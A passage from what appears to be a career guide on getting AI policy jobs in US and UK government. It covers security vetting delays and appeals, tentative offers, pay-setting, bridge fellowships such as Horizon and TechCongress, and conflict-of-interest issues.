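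The intelligence agencies can be far more restrictive. MI6's *AI Security Architect* (2026), carried by a commercial job board in May, advertised a job designing security controls for the foreign intelligence service's AI systems. Candidates had to be British citizens, though they could hold a second nationality, and had to obtain DV. They also had to live within commuting distance of central London, because MI6 allowed no remote or hybrid working. Even after ten years in the UK, the Brazilian engineer could not apply for this job without first becoming a British citizen.

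### How long UK vetting takes

The government publishes no current average times for SC or DV, and the last detailed figures come from a period when the system was performing badly. In April 2022, UKSV completed 7% of DV cases within its 95-day target, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In September 2022, it completed 15% of CTC and SC cases within its 25-day target. By November 2022, the shares had risen to 54% for DV and 36% for CTC and SC.

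High demand was a large part of the problem. The National Audit Office found that in 2021–22, requests for CTC and SC were 60% higher than forecast and requests for DV were 57% higher. UKSV had 877 staff in November 2022 but needed an estimated 1,145. At a hearing in February 2023, the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said UKSV had missed nearly all its targets since moving to the Cabinet Office. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, the committee later criticised "unacceptable delays" that could hold up government work.

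UKSV's performance has since improved. It finished a recovery programme on 1 April 2024 and was meeting all its targets for CTC, SC and DV by November 2025, according to a written answer from the security minister, Dan Jarvis, in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). But Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025) shows that Jarvis gave no figures when asked that month for the average time at each level. In April 2026 he repeated that UKSV was meeting its targets and said the government does not disclose detailed performance data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026).

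If the old targets still apply, UKSV aims to finish SC cases within 25 days and DV cases within 95. Jarvis referred to the targets in the committee's report but said that UKSV reviews its targets regularly, so applicants can't be certain of those numbers. Some cases take much longer, and the Institute for Government warns that DV can take more than six months. The targets also exclude the time AISI spends on interviews and the baseline check.

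### Starting early and moving between departments

Cabinet Office policy allows departments to make conditional appointments before vetting is complete, if they have assessed the risk. Someone appointed this way might start with OFFICIAL material after passing BPSS and take on SECRET work once SC is granted. It isn't clear from AISI's adverts whether it would allow this for a post that is conditional on SC, so candidates should ask before counting on an early start. UKSV advises candidates not to leave their current job until the sponsor has confirmed both the clearance and a start date.

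Under the 2024 standard, employers can also save time by completing the employment and criminal record checks while vetting is under way. They must still finish the identity and right-to-work checks before opening a vetting application. Candidates can help speed up the checks by having old payslips, referees' details and overseas police certificates ready.

Applicants don't normally need an existing clearance. Government policy is that employers shouldn't expect one except for short-term posts they must fill urgently, and AISI offers to sponsor successful candidates. Having one can still help, and AISI listed it as an advantage for the programme manager job. But the clearance belongs to the sponsor, not the individual. The UK government's *National Security Vetting Data Processing Privacy Notice* (2023) says that when someone changes department, the new employer may accept the existing clearance,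 review it against its own risks or make further enquiries. The Institute for Government says long vetting times are often the biggest cause of delay when civil servants move between departments.

### Refusal and appeal

According to the UK government's *SC* guidance pack, a candidate may receive clearance with restrictions or with "aftercare", usually a review of a particular risk after 18 months to two years. Assessors weigh past problems much as US adjudicators do, and consider whether the candidate has been open about them. A criminal record or a lack of UK residence doesn't automatically mean refusal.

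UKSV, the sponsoring department or a shared security unit may make the final decision on a clearance. Departments have had some discretion to disregard UKSV's advice. The UK government's *Documents relating to the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* show that the Foreign Office granted DV to Mandelson, who became ambassador to Washington, against the vetting officer's recommendation. After that case, in April 2026, the Prime Minister commissioned Sir Adrian Fulford to review the vetting system (UK government, *Vetting Review Terms of Reference*, 2026), so guidance on who decides may change.

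New recruits have weaker appeal rights than existing staff. Employees and contractors can appeal internally and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, if they notify it within 28 days of the internal result. The panel can only make recommendations. Under the 2018 policy, job applicants have no vetting appeal. UKSV's later guidance rules out an appeal for applicants "when no job offer has been made", so it is unclear whether a tentative offer is enough. Anyone refused at that stage can ask the organisation that made the decision whether they can appeal.

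Applicants may not learn why they failed vetting, because employers can withhold the reasons on national security or confidentiality grounds. They can still take a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, or ask the High Court to review whether the decision was lawful once they have exhausted other remedies. Applicants to MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine the intelligence material in the case.

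## Planning around the wait: parallel applications, competing offers and interim jobs

Waits in both countries are long and hard to predict, so applicants are better off planning for a range of start dates than for a single date. They are most at risk if they give up a salary, a home or another offer before the government has committed to hiring them.

### When to apply

For a US post with no classified work, it is sensible to apply six months before the start date, the upper end of Go Government's range. A Top Secret post needs longer. If selection takes three months and the clearance takes eight, the average for contractors, someone who wants to start in September 2027 would need to apply by about October 2026.

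Students therefore need to apply early in their final year, and fellowship deadlines can fall before that year begins. Applications for the Horizon Fellowship, which places technology specialists in US policy jobs, closed on 30 August 2026 for jobs starting in 2027. According to a notice from Rutgers, students could apply if they would graduate by summer 2027 and could start full-time by that August. Students applying for federal vacancies should check whether they must have their degree by the closing date.

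People in permanent jobs can apply at any time and stay put while they wait, but someone on a fixed contract has to count back from its last day to decide when to apply, and should assume that official timetables will slip. Fortune (2025) reported that OPM's director wanted the first US Tech Force cohort at work by the end of March 2026. In May, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the goal of 1,000, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

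### Why a mix of employers protects more

Applying for several federal jobs protects an applicant less than it seems to, because one freeze or shutdown can stop all the applications. Suppose an applicant has four federal applications, each with a 30% chance of success in normal conditions, and there is a 25% chance that a freeze blocks all four. The applicant then has a 57% chance of getting at least one job, and more federal applications cannot raise that above 75%. If two of the four applications go to employers the freeze doesn't affect, the chance rises to about 70%. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning holds for any realistic set.

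Congressional offices, state governments, think tanks and companies all hire outside the president's control. State governments also move faster than the federal government and attract fewer applicants, according to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Government contractors offer less protection because they depend on federal money. Fellowships in federal agencies also offer less protection, because the agency still has to bring the fellow in.

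Applying through a list shared by several agencies carries a further risk. Under the USAJOBS announcement for Tech Force that closed on 17 July 2026, a candidate who accepted a tentative offer from one agency could miss out on interviews and offers from the others, and one who declined an offer could also drop out of consideration. Candidates on such a list should decide which agencies they would accept before the first offer arrives. Reapplying takes less work, because applicants can usually reuse their general online assessment results for a year.

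### An offer on 1 March

Suppose a candidate receives a tentative offer on 1 March 2027 for a high-risk post that needs a Top Secret clearance, and the agency starts vetting that day. The averages given earlier give three very different dates. In the table, the firm offer arrives on the date shown, but in practice it may take longer.

| What the start depends on | Average | Date reached | First day after four weeks' notice | Time without pay if income stops on 15 May |
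|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination for a high-risk post | 24 days | 25 March | 22 April | None |
| Full process, government-wide | 148 days | 27 July | 24 August | About 10 weeks |
| Full process, contractors | 243 days | 30 October | 27 November | 24 weeks |

The three averages describe different groups, so they aren't the early, middle and late outcomes for one person. Many people will wait longer than their group's average.

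A candidate who stays in work until the firm offer needs only enough savings to cover a move and the weeks before the first federal pay arrives, so the start date matters little. Someone who graduates or finishes a contract on 15 May, with living costs of $4,000 a month, would spend about $9,600 of savings before a start on 27 July and about $22,000 before a start on 30 October. The October figure is the safer savings target unless the agency confirms that it will let the candidate start after a preliminary determination.

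Candidates need the same caution with housing. A candidate whose lease ends on 31 May could ask for a monthly renewal or a six-month one, which would run to the end of November and cover all three dates. Signing a lease in Washington in late March makes sense only with a firm offer. It also makes sense to wait for that offer before giving notice to an employer, even if the security office has already reported good news.

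### What a tentative offer commits each side to

A tentative offer commits the agency to continue with the checks, but not to employ the candidate. The candidate agrees to complete the forms and can still withdraw. The Pentagon's civilian personnel service tells managers to remind the person selected that the offer isn't final (DCPAS, 2021).

Official advice to candidates is just as cautious. The U.S. Forest Service's *Tentative Selection* page advises people not to resign or start moving before the official offer, which usually takes another 30 to 45 days. The National Park Service's *Onboarding Step 1* (2024) gives the same range and allows only five calendar days to accept the tentative offer. Both agencies mostly hire for work that has little to do with national security, so an AI policy candidate who needs a clearance shouldn't expect an official offer within 45 days. Federal Times advises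 jobseekers to keep searching, and not to turn down other jobs, until they have a final offer in writing.

A candidate with a second offer can ask that employer for more time and ask the agency for an earlier start. The second employer is more likely to agree to a specific extension than an open-ended one. For example, the candidate could ask for an extension to 2 April because the agency expects to make its preliminary determination by 25 March. The candidate can ask the agency whether the post allows a start before the investigation ends, whether any form is still missing, and whether the manager can request priority. Human resources staff can't shorten the investigation, but they may be able to find a file that nobody has sent on.

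Candidates often hesitate to tell their current employer that they plan to leave. ClearanceJobs (2023) advised a contractor whose federal start date was several months away either to wait until the usual few weeks before leaving or, if the relationship was good, to tell the employer early enough for it to find a replacement. Giving notice early is risky because the offer could still fall through. But investigators often contact current employers, so a manager may find out anyway, and would probably rather hear it from the employee.

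The case is stronger for telling the agency about a rival offer and telling an interim employer about the pending government job. An AI policy team may have only a handful of people. If its chosen candidate withdraws in the sixth month of vetting, the manager may have to start a new investigation for someone else, and the list of eligible applicants may have expired. A manager who knows about the other offer can stay in touch with a second choice. An interim employer who knows about the government job can plan short projects instead of training someone for work they won't finish. Candidates who are open may lose the interim job, but hiding the plan could damage their reputation in a field where many people know one another.

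### Whether a rival offer can raise federal pay

A higher offer from a company gives a candidate less bargaining power with a US federal agency than with a private employer. New employees start at the first of the ten steps in their General Schedule grade unless the agency finds that they have superior qualifications or meet a special need. Under OPM's *Superior Qualifications and Special Needs Pay-Setting Authority*, agencies may not consider a competing job offer when choosing a higher step. They may consider the candidate's skills, the gap between federal and private pay for similar work, and how hard the post has been to fill. Salary surveys and evidence of specialised work are therefore more useful than the offer letter.

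The General Services Administration (GSA) has stopped applying the 2024 rule that barred agencies from considering private-sector salary history, according to its *Superior Qualifications and Special Needs Pay Setting Authority* (2026). GSA believes later executive orders overrode the rule, although the text is still in the regulations. Federal Times suggests asking the lower-paying employer to match the higher offer. That might therefore work at GSA, but it shouldn't work at an agency that follows OPM's guidance.

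Candidates should bring up pay as soon as the tentative offer arrives, because the agency can approve a higher pay step only before the first day. They may also be able to get a bonus. Since 13 February 2026, agencies have been able to approve larger recruitment and relocation incentives without outside permission, according to PolicyRisk's *Uncle Sam Loosens Purse Strings* (2025). In return, the employee may have to stay for up to four years, so a bonus suits someone who already plans to remain.

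### Fellowships and other bridge roles

A bridge role (a fellowship, contract or job taken while a government application is pending) provides income and relevant experience. The best-known programmes run on fixed calendars, so they rarely help someone who starts looking only after a tentative offer arrives. Three in the table come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Programme details come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026), La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* and TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Tech Force pay is the range MeriTalk reported when the programme launched.

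| Programme | Length | Pay | Latest known deadline | Main eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, with possible renewal | Annual rates of $78,000, $130,000 or $190,000 and above, by level | 30 August 2026 | Right to work in the US |
| Horizon AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Starts as soon as possible | $170,000 to $200,000 or more; senior fellows from $250,000 | 22 July 2026 | US citizens with relevant experience |
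| Horizon AI Policy Career Accelerator | September 2026 to May 2027, part-time | No salary; funding requests of up to $100,000 | 21 June 2026 | Usually existing US work authorisation |
| TechCongress, 2026 cohort | 10 months, or 12 for mid-career fellows | $6,125 a month, or $96,720 a year for mid-career fellows | Rolling | At least 2 years' experience, or 8 for mid-career fellows |
| US Tech Force | 2 years, extendable to 4 | $150,000 to $200,000 expected | 17 July 2026 | US citizens and nationals |

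All of these programmes were active in 2026, but someone who gets a tentative government offer in March 2027 can't join a Horizon cohort whose applications closed the previous August. It therefore makes sense to apply for fellowships and government jobs at the same time. Horizon planned to make most of its 2027 offers by the end of November 2026. Fellows train remotely part-time from January to March, which they can combine with a job, and usually start their placements in the summer. Junior fellows can be placed only at think tanks.

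The Career Accelerator comes closest to directly supporting people through a gap. It accepts people who need money and introductions to get through a transition of 3 to 12 months. Once admitted, participants can request funding at any time during the programme, and Horizon decides each request based on how much it expects the money to help the person's policy career.

TechCongress places equal numbers of technologists in Republican and Democratic congressional offices. Sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026, and the organisation has announced a 2027 application cycle (TechCongress, 2026). The pay and fellowship length in the table may change for later cohorts.

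The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has for decades placed scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies for a year at a time. Its fellowships have normally required US citizenship and either a doctorate or an engineering master's degree with several years' experience. Applications have usually closed around 1 November for a start the following September. Before counting on a fellowship, candidates should check with AAAS whether the next class is going ahead and which agencies will take fellows.

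Tech Force is of limited use as an interim job because it requires another federal application, with its own checks and delays. It is unusually large, though. By comparison, the previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 people in a year, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). Tech Force appointments give no right to a later federal job. A bill described in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) would offer a faster route to one, but it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

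Horizon matches nearly 100% of its fellows with a host, and by its own count over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows, and 35 of them, roughly a quarter, became full-time congressional staff. These figures don't show that Horizon's fellows do better, because Horizon counts any policy job while TechCongress counts only jobs in Congress. Both programmes also choose people who might have found policy jobs without them.

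If a placement requires a clearance, the host agency has to sponsor it, because none of these programmes can grant one. Many placements don't require one. Most people on the Impact Fellowship, a similar programme run by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), go through a background screening but don't receive a clearance, according to FAS. Horizon's Rapid Response programme prefers applicants who have or have had a clearance, because they can start sooner.

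Think tanks and contractors hire throughout the year, so they are the more realistic choice for someone already waiting. A junior think tank job gives people time to publish and meet officials. A contractor such as RAND can sponsor a clearance if the work requires it, and a later government employer may accept that clearance. Candidates should ask whether they can do unclassified work while they wait for the clearance.

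### Routes for non-citizens

Many US think tanks employ non-citizens, and some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents (green card holders), though 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are even harder for them to get. Permanent residents can also apply for the Horizon Fellowship, but they may be ineligible for placements that need a clearance, according to a copy of its 2026 rules on Opportunity Desk. Horizon doesn't sponsor visas. It has previously let some international students work at think tanks during their first year of post-graduation work authorisation, so students on F-1 visas may want to ask whether it still does.

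The Career Accelerator also doesn't sponsor visas, but it considers exceptional international candidates whose plans don't require sponsorship, such as graduate school or remote research. Tech Force and the Rapid Response Fellowship are closed to permanent residents. Non-citizens should check TechCongress's current rules before applying. The UK may be a better prospect for technical specialists willing to move, because AISI can sponsor their visas.

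### When a bridge role causes problems later

An interim job can slow vetting if it gives investigators more to check. A six-month post abroad adds an address, foreign colleagues and perhaps a foreign bank account, and a research job funded by a foreign government raises questions about foreign influence. A candidate who changes jobs after submitting the security form should tell the security office promptly. Candidates can still take such work, but a domestic job with a manager who is easy to reach is simpler to verify.

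Conflicts of interest are a more common problem for people who work at an AI company while they wait. US ethics rules generally bar federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances. Employees may also have to stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Someone who spends six months at a leading AI laboratory and then joins CAISI might be unable to work on tests of that laboratory's models, which could be a large part of the job. Company shares can create conflicts for longer, because the employee may have to sell them or avoid related work.

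Before accepting an interim job at a company, a candidate can ask the agency's ethics office which government duties the job would put off limits. A confidentiality clause in the interim contract could make it harder to use what they learned there, and unvested shares could tie them to the company after they leave. A job at a think tank that takes money from AI companies raises milder concerns, but it is still worth knowing who funds the post.

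### Whether government is worth the wait

Supporters of waiting for a government job argue that policy ideas have little effect until someone in government turns them into law or carries them out. 80,000 Hours considers implementation a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas in many cases, and notes that senior officials often rely on fairly junior experts. People already in government can also act when a crisis makes new rules possible. An outsider who starts applying at that point could still be in vetting when the opportunity ends.

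80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* advises people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years to prefer routes that get them into AI work quickly. An eight-month clearance would take up 13% to 22% of that period. Government staff also have to carry out policies they may disagree with, while think tank researchers can publish criticism and still influence Congress if its members trust them. 80,000 Hours generally doesn't recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time.

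Both guides rely on judgement and examples rather than data on what people achieved in each kind of job. The case for waiting is strongest when the post carries real authority, such as writing export controls or deciding how the government tests models, and the candidate can do useful work in the meantime. It is much weaker for a junior post with vague duties, especially if the candidate would be living on savings. A candidate with a good outside offer could set a deadline in advance. In the March example, the candidate might wait until the end of July and, if the agency still can't confirm an early start, take the outside job and apply again later with more experience.
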